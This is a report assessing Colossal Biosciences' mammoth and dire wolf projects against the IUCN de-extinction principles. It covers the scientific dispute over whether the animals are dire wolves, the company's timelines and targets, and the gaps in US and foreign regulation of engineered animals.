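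Finally, no project should put a living species at risk of extinction, either directly or by taking resources from it (principles 28 to 30). The task force expected private money to pay for some of the early laboratory work but thought proxies would eventually need staff and funds that would otherwise go to living species. It wanted developers to disclose these costs to everyone affected and to compare the project with other ways of reaching the same goal. Bennett's study of conservation budgets, published the following year, is the kind of comparison this would require. The task force also wanted developers to state any commercial motives from the start. Private companies may find this uncomfortable because their budgets and plans are often confidential.

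### A cold-adapted elephant in the Arctic

Colossal's mammoth project is a real proposal to which the conditions can be applied. The company plans to edit Asian elephant cells to produce an animal that can live in the Arctic. Seddon, in comments to the Science Media Centre, called such animals "GMO Asian elephants". No such animal exists yet, so an assessor would have to rely on studies of mammoths, living elephants and other Arctic grazers.

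The expected benefit is colder ground, because snow insulates the soil in winter and large animals let the cold in when they trample the snow or dig through it. The permafrost then stays frozen and keeps its carbon. Mammoths may also have uprooted shrubs and trees, making room for grass, which reflects more sunlight. *Protection of Permafrost Soils from Thawing by Increasing Herbivore Density* describes simulations in which big herbivores kept 37 per cent of permafrost soils across the Arctic from thawing. The researchers assumed that the whole region could support as many animals per square kilometre as Pleistocene Park, a fenced rewilding experiment in north-east Siberia, but found that far fewer would still help.

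Whether grass would return is less certain. Sergei Zimov, the scientist behind Pleistocene Park, and his colleagues think cold grassland would still be the natural vegetation of north-east Siberia if large herbivores lived there. *Effects of large herbivore grazing on relics of the presumed mammoth steppe* examines this claim, which implies that the plants changed because the animals disappeared. Other researchers think a wetter and warmer climate changed the plants and the animals then died out. *Late Quaternary dynamics of Arctic biota from ancient environmental genomics*, a study of ancient DNA from 535 samples of permafrost and lake sediment, gives the climate explanation some support. It found that animal diversity fell where conditions became wetter, and that mammoths lasted longest in northern Siberia, where the old vegetation survived. If climate was the main cause, adding elephants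 to a warming Arctic may not bring back the grass.

The elephant therefore meets principle 1 only weakly. It is reasonable to expect that large herbivores would help, but nobody can yet judge whether an edited elephant would.

The proposed mammoth proxy fails principle 2 on present evidence, because living animals can already do some of what it is meant to do. *Restoring Nature's Backbone* (Nicholls, 2006) describes how about thirty bison were flown nearly 5,000 miles from Canada to Yakutia to restore lost grazing. *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction* also mentions experiments with horses in Siberia and musk-oxen in Greenland, which suggest that grazing can help turn wet tundra into drier grassland. *Assessing contemporary Arctic habitat availability for a woolly mammoth proxy* (Poquérusse, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports that caribou, horses and bison have lowered soil temperatures by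 1.9°C compared with ungrazed land. The best argument for an elephant is that none of these animals can uproot a tree. To pass, Colossal would have to show that uprooting trees matters enough to justify the extra cost and risk, and that people could not clear them more cheaply.

Consent under principle 7 cannot be judged because nobody has proposed a release site. Poquérusse and colleagues, who include Colossal's founders Lamm and Church, studied Alaska's North Slope as a possible habitat. They wrote that any reintroduction must draw on conversations with local communities and legislators. That is weaker than requiring consent, since a company can hold a conversation and then ignore the answer. Deciding whom to ask would also be difficult, because a mammoth could range over a radius of more than 200 kilometres and one herd might pass through the land of several communities, some of which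 depend on caribou.

The elephant scores high on the risk factors in principle 10. Mammoths disappeared from mainland Siberia about 3,900 years ago, and since the last ice age shrubs, moss and forest have replaced much of the grassland they fed on. Even after many edits, the animal's genome would still differ from a mammoth's at a great many points. The animal would interact strongly with other species, because the project is meant to change the vegetation. Elephants also learn much of what they know from older members of the herd, and no older animal could teach these calves how to survive an Arctic winter. A high score does not rule out release under the principles, but the assessment has to be more thorough.

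Poquérusse and colleagues have done a small part of that assessment. They estimated how much digestible food grows on the North Slope each year and divided it by what a mammoth would eat, about 78 to 104 kilograms of forage a day. They concluded that the region could in theory support about 48,000 animals. Several of their choices were cautious, such as leaving out moss, lichen and evergreen shrubs, which mammoths may have eaten. But they used average food supplies over the year, although Arctic winters last nine or ten months and food is scarcest then. They also left out predators, disease and competition, and acknowledged that nobody knows whether mammoths would take food from caribou. The estimate shows only that summer growth might feed a herd, not that a herd would be safe.

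The elephant could pass principle 13, because a strong fence can hold an elephant and keepers could track every animal by collar. Nobody has yet proposed the limits at which a fenced trial would stop. Asian elephants carry their calves for nearly two years and take a decade or more to mature, so breeding a herd large enough to affect the soil would take decades. A fenced trial also could not show how far the animals would roam or how they would affect migrating caribou, two of the things local people would most want to know.

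Removal under principle 17 would be feasible for a small herd, because the animals would be huge, slow to breed and easy to see from the air. It would become much harder as the herd grew and spread over remote country. Capturing or shooting thousands of animals that the public had been thrilled to see would also meet fierce opposition. This conflicts with principle 1, because the climate benefit that is supposed to justify the release depends on having a large population. A few dozen elephants could do almost nothing for the climate, and a population large enough to protect permafrost across the Arctic would be very difficult to remove.

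### What the principles leave undecided

The task force hoped that following the principles "might head off ill-conceived projects", but the principles are voluntary. It also called for "extremely precautionary policies and enforcement mechanisms" to be in place before any attempt at de-extinction, but did not make anyone responsible for creating them.

The IUCN's principles set no numerical limits for lost vegetation, infected wildlife or injured people. They say that animals must be removed if their effects are "unacceptable", and that a trial must stop if it reaches chosen thresholds. Leaving out figures makes sense because a sensible limit for a pigeon would be useless for an elephant, but it also lets a developer choose generous limits and still follow the principles.

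The 38 principles also don't specify who decides whether a project has met them. In a later chapter on policy, the task force cited the IUCN's older guidelines on invasive species, under which a biosecurity agency would authorise introductions. But those guidelines are also voluntary, and not every country has such an agency. In practice, the developer may write the risk assessment, set the limits and declare that the project has passed.

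The task force described moral hazard, restorative justice and hubris, but stated that none of the principles settles these basic ethical questions. It wrote that developers must minimise suffering and decide in advance when they would put animals down, but that animal welfare was not its immediate focus. Browning (2018), in *Won't Somebody Please Think of the Mammoths*, argues that the debate as a whole has neglected animal welfare, and examines how cloning, captive rearing and release may harm animals.

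The principles on proxies are still marked version 1.0. The IUCN's translocation specialists, now led by Moehrenschlager, set 22 targets for 2021 to 2025 (IUCN, 2025). These include a statement on genetics and guidelines for moving seahorses and mosses, but not a revision of the principles. IUCN members did vote on a broader policy for synthetic biology in 2025, and Revive & Restore welcomed the outcome.

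### Animals that never leave captivity

The largest gap in the principles is that, as worded, they do not cover companies that make proxies but do not release them. The principles address release for the benefit of conservation. The task force wrote that it had not designed them for biological research, commercial exploitation or public display, though they "might have some relevance" there.

Colossal claims that its dire wolf project complies with the IUCN's principles, but also says it has no plans to release the wolves. A company with no such plans cannot claim to comply. Principle 34 makes release a necessary step towards a proxy's conservation goals, and under principle 32 nobody should plan to keep every animal in captivity forever. The project therefore fails at least these two principles if they cover the wolves, and Colossal has nothing to comply with if they don't.

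The principles give Colossal some support. Principle 1 counts fewer losses among other species as a benefit, and the company argues that its wolf research produced a cloning method it has already used for the critically endangered red wolf. The task force listed such spin-offs among the possible advantages of making proxies. But principle 30 calls for a comparison with other ways of reaching the same goal, such as developing the method on living wolves from the start.

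The IUCN's own specialists did not treat captivity as an exemption. In the IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group's *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), twelve of them concluded that the project did not follow the principles, because the dire wolf no longer has an ecological niche and the animals would not restore any function. One of the twelve, Mike Hoffmann, had been the steering committee's link to the task force in 2016. They also denied that the wolves were proxies, which is slightly awkward because one could reply that principles about proxies then do not apply to them. Their position makes sense if the principles also cover failed attempts to make a proxy, and the task force did define de-extinction as "any attempt".

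That reading is more sensible because several of the conditions apply before any animal is born, including the expected benefit, the comparison with living species, the choice of candidate and the disclosure of costs. Surrogate mothers can suffer, and voters can come to believe that extinction is reversible, even if no animal is released. Captivity may also be only the first stage of a project. Under principle 6, developers should use captive animals to study how a proxy behaves before they decide whether to release it, so a herd kept for research and a herd kept for later release could look the same for years. Only the company would know whether it planned a release, and it could change that plan later.

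## Colossal's promises and the dire wolf announcement, 2021 to 2026

When Colossal started in 2021, it promised to bring back the woolly mammoth, with a pregnancy in 2027 and a birth in 2028, according to *The Woolly Mammoth's Comeback Is Taking Longer Than Expected* (Kluger, 2026). In August 2026, Ben Lamm publicly postponed the birth to the early 2030s.

### The mammoth timetable

The original dates left almost no room for delay. An Asian elephant carries a calf for about 22 months, so a birth by the end of 2028 required a pregnancy by about February 2027. In April 2025 the company still expected to meet that deadline, telling Kluger (2025), for *The Return of the Dire Wolf*, that it had edited 25 of the 85 genes it meant to change and would have embryos ready to implant by the end of 2026. Sixteen months later Lamm was much vaguer: "We don't have a hard date. Not 2036, but not 2030 either."

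The growing number of genes to edit explains much of the delay. Colossal first expected to edit about 60, but by August 2026 the figure had reached about 150 and was still rising. The company had edited 25 by April 2025, about a sixth of the longer list. Its scientists had found genes and genetic switches that helped mammoths keep heat in by giving them shorter tails and ears about a tenth the size of an elephant's. They had also dissected elephant skin and found rudimentary oil glands, which a thick coat needs and which earlier researchers thought elephants lacked.

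Colossal set a date before it knew how many genes it would have to edit, and repeated that date after the list had grown by almost a third. Researchers often underestimate a problem before they have studied it, and Lamm deserves some credit for admitting the delay two years before the deadline. Some outsiders were already sceptical. When Lamm told ABC News that the company was on target for 2028, the biologist Jerry Coyne offered to bet a thousand dollars against it in *ABC News (and me) on the Dire Wolf "de-extinction"*, published on Why Evolution Is True. He suggested that an animal should count as a mammoth if it had at least 50 gene edits and was ready for release on the tundra. Without such a definition, a company can decide after the calf is born how closely it had to resemble a mammoth.

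It will be harder to hold Colossal to the new target because Lamm's answer, taken literally, covers every year from 2031 to 2035. A birth in 2031 would need a pregnancy by about February 2030, but Lamm could still be right if there is no pregnancy by then.

Kluger put Colossal's value at $10.2 billion in April 2025, after a $200 million investment from TWG Global. Revive & Restore, by comparison, had raised $40 million since 2012. Colossal had also spun off two companies, one that develops microbes and enzymes to break down plastic and one that sells software for drug development. Lamm, who has an interest in a high estimate, thought Colossal's genome-engineering technologies alone were worth "tens of billions of dollars". The company's valuation reflects what investors would pay for shares and does not show whether the science works.

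Vincent Lynch, an evolutionary biologist at the University at Buffalo, told The Wildlife Society that Colossal's real goal was the technology, and that it did not need de-extinction to sell it. If he is right, investors lose little when the mammoth is late and have no strong reason to insist on accurate dates.

### The woolly mice

In March 2025 Colossal presented 38 "woolly mice" with long golden hair as a step towards the mammoth. Hawks writes in *Dire wolves are just the beginning* that the company's scientists had edited up to nine genes that affect fur and pigment. The mice thrived and passed the coat on to their pups.

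The experiment showed that scientists could change several genes in one animal without obvious harm and produce a visible trait that its young inherit. Mice are convenient for this work because their pregnancies last about 20 days, so a failed edit sets researchers back weeks instead of years. But the experiment did not show that the same changes would give an elephant a mammoth's coat, since elephants have only sparse bristles. It also did not test later steps, such as cloning an elephant or carrying an edited calf to term.

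Kluger wrote in 2026 that researchers would need to test the edits in a larger mammal. Colossal has promised a woolly pig but has given no date. Its experiments on elephant cells are more directly relevant. The scientists put pieces of the mammoth's regulatory DNA, which controls how active genes are, into living elephant skin cells and watched gene activity rise or fall. Hawks, who had been very critical of mammoth de-extinction, wrote that the mice and the wolves had made him think about it differently but had not entirely changed his mind.

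### How Colossal made the wolves

The dire wolf project began with two fossils, a tooth about 13,000 years old from Ohio and a skull about 72,000 years old from Idaho. Gedman, Pirovich and colleagues recovered DNA from both and read each position in the genome 3.4 times on average from the tooth and 12.8 times from the skull (*On the ancestry and evolution of the extinct dire wolf*, 2025).

The team lined up the fragments of ancient DNA against a reference genome from a living Greenland wolf. Fragments that differ too much from the wolf's DNA fail to match and drop out, which makes the dire wolf look more like a grey wolf than it was. To reduce this bias, the team used the matches to correct the reference genome and then matched the fragments again, six times in all. The resulting genome differed from the Greenland wolf's at about 14.6 million places, and about 17 per cent of it remained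 blank.

Colossal then chose which differences to copy. In its press release *Colossal Announces World's First De-Extinction* (2025), Colossal Biosciences reported 20 edits in 14 genes, aimed mainly at the animals' size, muscles and coat. Fifteen of the 20 edits reproduced exact dire wolf variants. The dire wolf had variants in three pigment genes that would have given it a pale coat, but changes in those genes can make grey wolves deaf or blind. The scientists therefore disabled two other genes, which lightens a grey wolf's coat safely. For LCORL, a gene that affects body size, they used the version found in the largest grey wolves.

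These choices made sense for the animals' health. They also mean that the white coat and some of the extra size, the features people notice first, come from changes already known in living wolves and dogs.

To make the animals, the scientists drew blood from a grey wolf and isolated cells that line blood vessels. They edited these cells with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, and checked the edited genomes. They then moved the nuclei into 45 dog eggs that had had their own nuclei removed, and put the resulting embryos into two large hound mixes. One embryo took hold in each dog. Romulus and Remus were born by caesarean section on 1 October 2024, and a third surrogate gave birth to Khaleesi on 30 January 2025.

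None of the wolves contains DNA from a fossil, because the scientists edited grey wolf DNA to match the ancient sequence. Lamm blurred this in the release by saying that his team took DNA from an old tooth and a skull "and made healthy dire wolf puppies".

The cloning worked far better than it had for the bucardo. Kluger reported no miscarriages or stillbirths among the surrogate dogs, but a fourth pup died, and Colossal's release did not mention it.

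### The announcement and the paper

Colossal showed the wolves to a journalist before sharing its data with other scientists. Kluger met Romulus and Remus on 24 March 2025, after agreeing to keep their location secret. On 7 April, Colossal issued its release and TIME published his cover story. Scientific American's *Did Scientists Actually De-Extinct the Dire Wolf?* reported that a preprint, a paper posted before peer review, was still to come. Gedman and colleagues posted it on 11 April, and the IUCN's canid specialists published their objections on 18 April. Meanwhile, Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, used the news to praise innovation over regulation.

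Several later reports got the dates wrong. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of 'Dire Wolves' Reveals About the Future* (2026) dated the first announcement to 2024, and The Wildlife Society wrote that one dog had given birth to all three pups in October 2024.

The preprint covered the ancestry of dire wolves, but most readers wanted to know how Colossal made its animals. Lynch complained that outsiders knew nothing about the altered genes except what the company claimed in its release. The data files for *On the ancestry and evolution of the extinct dire wolf* (2025) include the reconstructed genome and a list of variants found in both fossils. Other scientists can use these files to check what Colossal learned about the extinct animal, but they would need DNA from the living wolves to check how it used that knowledge.

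The preprint also supported the release less than the company suggested. Colossal had announced that the grey wolf was the dire wolf's closest living relative. Gedman and colleagues traced about two-thirds of dire wolf ancestry to a sister lineage of the group containing grey wolves, coyotes and dholes (Asian wild dogs). On that family tree, the dire wolf is no more closely related to the grey wolf than to coyotes or dholes.

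Colossal also stressed that dire wolves and grey wolves share 99.5 per cent of their DNA. A palaeogeneticist at the University of Otago replied that this still leaves more than 12 million differences, as Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* reported. Colossal made only twenty edits, but the count alone does not show whether that was enough, because many differences in DNA have no visible effect and some of those counted are ordinary variation between individual animals. Colossal was betting that a few well-chosen edits could recreate the traits that mattered, which can be tested by measuring the wolves.

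### Whether the animals are dire wolves

In the release, Colossal called the dire wolf "the world's first successfully de-extincted animal". Beth Shapiro, its chief science officer, told Scientific American that the company was using a "morphological species concept", which defines a species by its form. Many biologists instead define a species as a group whose members can interbreed and produce fertile young. Smithsonian magazine quoted Shapiro as saying that she would call the animal a dire wolf if it looked and acted like one, and that taxonomists among her colleagues would disagree.

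Her position has some basis. Palaeontologists classify fossils largely by shape because nobody can test whether an extinct animal would have bred with a living one, and they first described the dire wolf this way in the 1850s. But they had only bones, which do not show coat colour.

The dire wolf is also an especially poor candidate for a definition based on looks. It came to resemble the grey wolf through convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar bodies because they live in similar ways. A 2021 ancient DNA study co-authored by Shapiro showed that the two belonged to different lineages despite their similar skeletons. Colossal calls its large grey wolves dire wolves based on their appearance, even though the two species looked similar enough to be confused.

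The IUCN's canid specialists rejected the name "dire wolf" even by Colossal's own standard. They found no evidence that the animals differed in form from grey wolves or resembled dire wolves, and added that scientists know too little about the dire wolf's form and behaviour. For the same reasons, they refused to call the animals proxies for dire wolves.

Colossal has since released adult weights of 60.8 kilograms for Romulus and 59.9 for Remus, about a third more than an average grey wolf, as The Straits Times reported. This matches the preprint's estimate of about 60 kilograms for the smaller of the two dire wolf subspecies. But Gedman and colleagues also wrote that dire wolves were about the size of the largest living grey wolves, so the weights fit either animal. A scan of the skull and jaw would be a better test, because dire wolves had larger jaw muscles and a stronger bite. Kluger also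 listed "characteristic vocalizations" among the recreated traits, but nobody can verify this because there are no recordings of dire wolves.

Julie Meachen, a co-author of the preprint, told Smithsonian magazine that she did not think the animals were dire wolves. The palaeoecologist Jacquelyn Gill pointed out that she has more than 14 Neanderthal genes and nobody calls her a Neanderthal. Her joke works against a genetic definition, but Shapiro was not using one. Gill's stronger objection is that an animal's role in its ecosystem depends partly on behaviour learned from earlier generations, and there are no living dire wolves to teach these pups.

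Shapiro later told New Scientist, "Our animals are grey wolves with 20 edits that are cloned." She said the company had been open about this from the start and used "dire wolves" only colloquially. The release did describe editing grey wolf cells, but its first sentence announced the rebirth of an extinct species. When Live Science asked Colossal about her remarks, a spokesperson repeated that the company had brought back the dire wolf. Colossal Biosciences' later release, *Colossal Celebrates the First Birthday of Romulus & Remus* (2025), called the pair "the first living dire wolves in thousands of years".

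In December 2026 Lamm still insisted, "They are dire wolves." He added that what other people called them was a question of words and taxonomy, not biology. If so, the claim to have reversed an extinction is also a question of words, because it depends entirely on calling the animals dire wolves.

### Colossal's document and the specialists' statement

Colossal published a document on how the project aligns with the IUCN principles. It is worded much more cautiously than the company's publicity, and in places it comes close to the specialists' view.

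| Question | Colossal's document | The canid specialists |
|---|---|---|
| What are the animals? | "Proxy dire wolves", inevitably different from the originals in significant ways | Neither dire wolves nor proxies |
| Do they help conservation? | Yes, as a test of gene editing and a source of cloning methods for living species | No, although the work on wolf cells is a scientific breakthrough |
| Do they have an ecological role? | No, because grey wolves now fill it | No, because much of the prey is gone and grey wolves occupy the niche |
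| Do they take resources from living species? | No, because the money comes from new private sources | Company money can help, but talk of reversing extinction diverts attention |
| Could they harm living species? | No, because they stay in a secure preserve | They may weaken the conservation status of the grey wolf in the United States |

The specialists and Colossal agree that the animals have no ecological role but disagree about whether this matters. The specialists consider it a failure to follow the principles. Colossal replies that it never meant to replace the dire wolf in nature and is developing tools for living species. That is a reasonable purpose for a research project, but it means the claimed conservation benefit depends almost entirely on the red wolf.

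Colossal announced four cloned red wolves alongside the dire wolves and called them critically endangered. The cells came from wild canids in south-west Louisiana. Kluger described the canids of that coast as carrying coyote genes as well as red wolf variants that the official breeding population has lost. Those variants could be useful because fewer than 20 red wolves survive in the wild and the species badly needs new genetic diversity, but the coyote genes make it uncertain whether the clones should count as red wolves. The clones will spend their lives in captivity, so Colossal has demonstrated a promising method but has not yet strengthened the wild population.

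Colossal and the specialists disagree less about resources than it seems. Colossal wrote that it had neither received nor applied for research money from bodies such as the US National Science Foundation. The specialists did not dispute this, and they welcomed commercial partners. They were worried about moral hazard, which private funding does not prevent.

Some of the document's assurances are weaker than they sound. Colossal wrote that it shares its methods through peer-reviewed publications, but the footnote cites the preprint. It promised to stop or change the project according to "clearly established thresholds" but did not state any. It also compared keeping the wolves in captivity to the trial stage of a release, although it has no plans to release them.

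The document differs even more from the company's website, where Colossal Biosciences says it is proud to return the dire wolf "to its rightful place in the ecosystem". In the document, Colossal concedes that grey wolves have taken that place and that recreating Ice Age ecosystems would be neither feasible nor sound. Specialists may read these qualifications, but most of the public will see only the website.

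Re:wild's *Guiding Principles*, which set out how the conservation organisation and Colossal's nonprofit arm will work together, treat free, prior and informed consent as a right of Indigenous peoples, whereas the IUCN, in its principles, asked only for a special effort to obtain their approval. The commitment may face an early test in North Dakota, where the MHA Nation, made up of three affiliated tribes, has said it would like to keep dire wolves on its land. Colossal was studying the possibility in 2025.

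### Colossal's own measures of success

Colossal set three numerical targets in the document. The first is for at least two conservation programmes to adopt its editing or cloning methods by 2027. The red wolf work does not clearly count, because Colossal cloned those animals itself. In 2025 it was in advanced discussions with North Carolina about tools for red wolf recovery, and the agreement it signed with the US Fish and Wildlife Service in 2026 covers the storage and study of tissue. Neither is a programme that uses the methods to breed animals. Colossal did not define "adopting", so it could count a pilot project or a partner that it pays.

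The second target is for five scientific publications to cite the dire wolf genome data within three years, by about April 2028. Anyone with access to a citation database can check whether this happens. The target is easy to meet because Colossal did not exclude its own papers or papers that criticise the company. Five citations would show that scientists found the data worth mentioning, which has little to do with whether the project helps any living species.

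The third is that no animal escapes. None of the reports on the wolves mentions an escape, and the precautions include a ten-foot fence, cameras and drones. But the preserve is secret, so an outsider would probably learn of an escape only if someone saw a wolf or Colossal announced it.

None of the three targets is about the number of red wolves or other endangered animals in the wild, so Colossal could meet them all without improving any species' chance of survival.

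### Two more pups and a captive population

On 1 December 2026 Colossal announced two more pups, Baer and Ghost. *Two New Dire Wolf Puppies Boost Colossal Biosciences' Quest* (Kluger, 2026) gives their birth dates as 26 September and 30 October. They are clones of each other, made from a different grey wolf than the first three pups. The scientists edited the same genes with slight variations, and Shapiro told National Geographic that they wanted to know whether the edits would change a different wolf lineage by the same amount. Christopher Preston, an environmental philosopher at the University of Montana who was not involved in the work, thought the question worthwhile because a gene's effect depends on the rest of the genome.

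Matt James, Colossal's chief animal officer, said the company wanted a self-sustaining population that would breed naturally on one or more reserves, without release into the wild. That is a change from April 2025, when Scientific American reported that Colossal had no plans to breed the wolves.

The company is a long way from that goal. James described DNA from 50 different wolves as the "gold standard" for such a population, though some captive programmes have started with 10 or 12. Colossal has used DNA from two. Lamm has said he wants six to eight animals, which would be enough for a pack, but the pack could not sustain itself for long without inbreeding. The wolves would also need more space, since their preserve covers about three square miles and wild packs hunt over 50 to 1,000. Colossal would have to pay for the land and the wolves' care indefinitely, the kind of cost Bennett warned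 about.

It also has no females that can breed. Both donor wolves were male, so all five clones carry male (XY) sex chromosomes. Khaleesi nevertheless developed outwardly female anatomy, but she has no functional ovaries and cannot reproduce. Colossal introduced her in 2025 as a female, and Shapiro told National Geographic that her condition "was a surprise to us".

A genetic or hormonal variation can have this effect in ordinary wolves and in humans, so Khaleesi's condition does not prove that editing or cloning harmed her, though a single case is not enough to rule that out. Colossal justified lifelong observation of the wolves partly as a way to catch unexpected effects of editing, and her condition is a good opportunity to show that the observation works. A published veterinary report would let other scientists look for a cause.

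James said the team would use cells from female wolves next. An escape would matter more once there are fertile females. The animals are close enough to ordinary grey wolves that they could probably breed with them, and Lynch has warned of harm if the edited genes spread into wild wolves or coyotes.

### Who could check the claims

An independent laboratory could confirm the 20 edits within weeks if Colossal gave it blood samples from the wolves. Anatomists could compare scans of Romulus and Remus with fossil skulls almost as quickly, since Colossal describes both wolves as fully grown. The company could settle much of the argument about resemblance this way without revealing where the animals live. Judging the benefit to red wolves will take years and will require evidence from the wildlife agencies that manage them.

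Outsiders have seen little so far. Kluger visited a small enclosure, not the preserve itself, and Colossal did not let ABC News see the wolves up close. American Humane, an animal welfare charity, has certified the preserve, but its chief executive also said in Colossal's release that the company's technology might be "the key to reversing the sixth mass extinction", which suggests the charity is more an admirer of the company than a sceptical inspector.

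Even simple facts are hard to confirm under these conditions. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that Baer was born on 18 September and weighed 9.1 kilograms, whereas Kluger gave the birth date as 26 September and the weight as 6.7 kilograms. Both articles appeared on the day of the announcement, and a reader cannot tell which is right without asking Colossal.

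## What regulators could do and what they did, 2021 to 2026

No US law deals specifically with de-extinction, as Sobkowicz notes in *Dire Wolves Highlight Dire Need for De-extinction Regulation*. An agency that wanted to inspect Colossal's animals or records would have to use a law Congress passed for another purpose. Four agencies administer laws that might apply to the company, but none has announced that it approved the dire wolves or tried to stop them.

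| Agency and law | What triggers its power | Whether the dire wolves did |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | A deliberate, heritable change to an animal's genome | Yes, but the FDA can choose not to require approval |
| Department of Agriculture, Animal Welfare Act and Animal Health Protection Act | Research on live animals; imports or products that could spread disease to livestock | Yes for welfare, probably not for imports |
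| Fish and Wildlife Service, Endangered Species Act | A species on the endangered or threatened list | Not as dire wolves, possibly as grey wolves |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Toxic Substances Control Act | A chemical substance, which can include engineered DNA | Probably not |

### Edited DNA as an animal drug

The FDA has the widest reach, because the law's definition of a drug includes articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The agency applies this definition to DNA and regulates every intentional alteration of an animal's DNA as a "new animal drug", whether the animal is for medicine or farming, according to *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026) by NSCEB, a biotechnology commission that Congress created. The Department of Agriculture had considered taking over some of this work, but an agreement in May 2024 left the FDA in charge,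 as the law firm Covington explained in *FDA Updates Its Approach to Genomic Alterations in Animals* (2024).

A developer generally needs approval before marketing a genetically altered animal, but the FDA waives this requirement for many products. Under the FDA's *Heritable Intentional Genomic Alterations in Animals* (2024), developers need not consult the agency about research animals that people do not eat, such as mice, if they are kept in "contained and controlled laboratory conditions". For other alterations that may be low-risk, the developer submits data and the FDA decides, usually within 180 days, whether to ask for a full application. It considers, among other things, whether the animals could establish themselves in the environment.

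Colossal's wolves only partly fit the research exemption. They are not raised for food, and the company keeps them fenced in for observation, but in a 2,000-acre preserve rather than a laboratory. The FDA may think the exemption applies anyway, or that a company with no animals for sale needs no approval yet. FDA's *Intentional Genomic Alterations (IGAs) in Animals* lists the alterations that the agency has reviewed and excused from full approval. The list includes glowing aquarium fish, cattle, and pigs used as models of human disease, but no wolves.

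The FDA has authority over animals like Colossal's wolves, though it can decline to use it. Victoria Sutton, a law professor at Texas Tech University, went too far when she argued in Native News Online that the wolves fell in a "non-regulated space", partly because Colossal did not claim to cure a disease. The FDA reviewed the glowing fish even though they do not cure anything either.

That choice affects Colossal's publicity as well as safety. The FDA approves an alteration only if it is safe for the animal and does what the developer claims. In a full review, Colossal would have had to explain what its edits were for, show that they worked and report unintended changes elsewhere in the genome, and someone outside the company would have examined the evidence. The FDA would not have ruled on whether the animals were dire wolves, and it publishes summaries of its risk reviews only with the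 developer's permission.

The FDA may find it harder to stay out if a wolf is sold or sent to another state, because its approval rules apply to products that enter interstate commerce. These rules would not have covered the bucardo, an unedited clone, because the FDA does not count a copy of a conventionally bred animal as altered (Corey 2021, *A Black-Footed Ferret and U.S. Law*).

### Welfare, endangered species and chemicals

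The Department of Agriculture enforces the Animal Welfare Act, and Colossal says it has registered the preserve and accepts inspections. Inspectors can check how the animals live but have no power to judge whether the company should have made them. The department also issues import permits for tissue that might carry disease. Sutton thinks Colossal avoided this requirement by using American tissue for the wolves, but might need a permit to import elephant tissue for the mammoth. She mentions a developer who was convicted of importing embryos and tissue without a permit, not of using them for cloning.

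The government has never listed the dire wolf or the mammoth under the Endangered Species Act. Corey thinks a clone of a listed species would probably be protected too, but is much less sure about a clone of an extinct species. When the Fish and Wildlife Service lists a species, it must generally designate critical habitat. The Act defines this mainly as land the species occupies when it is listed, and a species that died out thousands of years ago occupies none.

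Colossal's choice of name could therefore have legal consequences. The Act does not cover dire wolves. If a court agreed with the IUCN's specialists that Colossal's animals are grey wolves, any protection would depend on the grey wolf's status in the state where they live, which Colossal keeps secret.

The Endangered Species Act can act as a check when it applies. In 2020 a team coordinated by Revive & Restore cloned an endangered black-footed ferret from cells frozen in the 1980s. The team first needed a federal recovery permit, according to a New Republic article that called for a similar permit for de-extinction. Such a permit would make a developer justify a project before any animal was born, which the IUCN recommends in its principles but cannot enforce. Congress would probably have to amend the Act to create this permit.

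The EPA has the weakest claim to jurisdiction. It has long treated engineered DNA as a chemical substance, and Corey argues that it could assess the environmental risks of cloning on that basis. But its authority over the DNA might not extend to a living animal. The Toxic Substances Control Act also excludes drugs, so the FDA's view that edited DNA is an animal drug leaves the EPA little to regulate.

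*How to Permit Your Mammoth* (Carlin, Wurman and Zakim, 2014) compared releasing de-extinct animals into the wild with returning living species to places they had vanished from and with releasing genetically modified organisms. Federal agencies already write environmental impact statements for both. However, the law requires these statements only for federal actions, and Sutton points out that a private release with no government money or involvement would not need one. An FDA approval would count as federal involvement, but a decision not to require approval probably would not, so that decision may also remove the legal reason for anyone to study the animal's effects on the environment.

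### Proposals for better rules

*In the Era of Jurassic Park* (Woodward, 2026) argues for soft law, meaning standards and guidelines that nobody can directly enforce. Legislation moves too slowly for the technology, she writes, and each agency is confined to its own subject and country. She counts the IUCN's principles and the FDA's guidance as examples. The FDA's guidance is not binding, but it explains how the agency applies a binding statute, and the agency can still act if it learns of a danger. The IUCN has no such power over Colossal.

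Sobkowicz wants the Fish and Wildlife Service to decide which species a company may try to revive, with other agencies handling farming, food and medical uses. This would fill the largest gap, since no agency now has to consider whether a project is worth its risks. It would also give the decision to a service whose political leaders turned out to be enthusiastic about Colossal.

Australia and New Zealand regulate the organism itself. Under Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000, anyone who wants to make, breed, keep or release a genetically modified organism needs authorisation unless an exemption applies. New Zealand's Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996 takes a similar approach, although in December 2024 the government introduced a bill to replace it with looser rules for gene technology. A company making thylacine or moa proxies in those countries would need permission early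 on, even if it never planned to sell or release one. But it could do the editing in Texas and face those laws only when it imported the animals. European Union law is less clear. Azevedo and Magalhães-Sant'Ana (2025), in *Reviving the Dire Wolf?*, concluded that EU law lacks the scope to classify or protect such animals.

### The checks Colossal chose

Colossal Biosciences describes more supervision than the law requires. Its *Who oversees ethical review of Colossal's research?* names an animal care committee, the charity American Humane and the Department of Agriculture as the company's main overseers. Colossal also has more than 130 advisers on six boards, including an Indigenous Council and a youth board. Committees in Tasmania and Mauritius are meant to guide the eventual return of the thylacine and the dodo.

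The animal care committee is the only body Colossal set up itself that clearly has the power to stop an experiment. According to Colossal Biosciences, the committee must approve procedures before they begin and can require immediate changes. The company calls it independent because it is separate from the research teams. Federal rules require research facilities to have such a committee, but its independence is modest because the head of the facility appoints the members and only one of them must have no other connection to the facility.

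American Humane praised the wolves' spacious habitat. Azevedo and Magalhães-Sant'Ana also thought the wolves' current welfare might be manageable, but they raised two concerns that good housing does not resolve. Keepers took the first pups from their surrogate mother after a few days and raised them by hand, which can lead to abnormal behaviour later. The wolves also had very few companions, though wolves normally live in packs. Both concerns are reasons for long-term study by people independent of the company.

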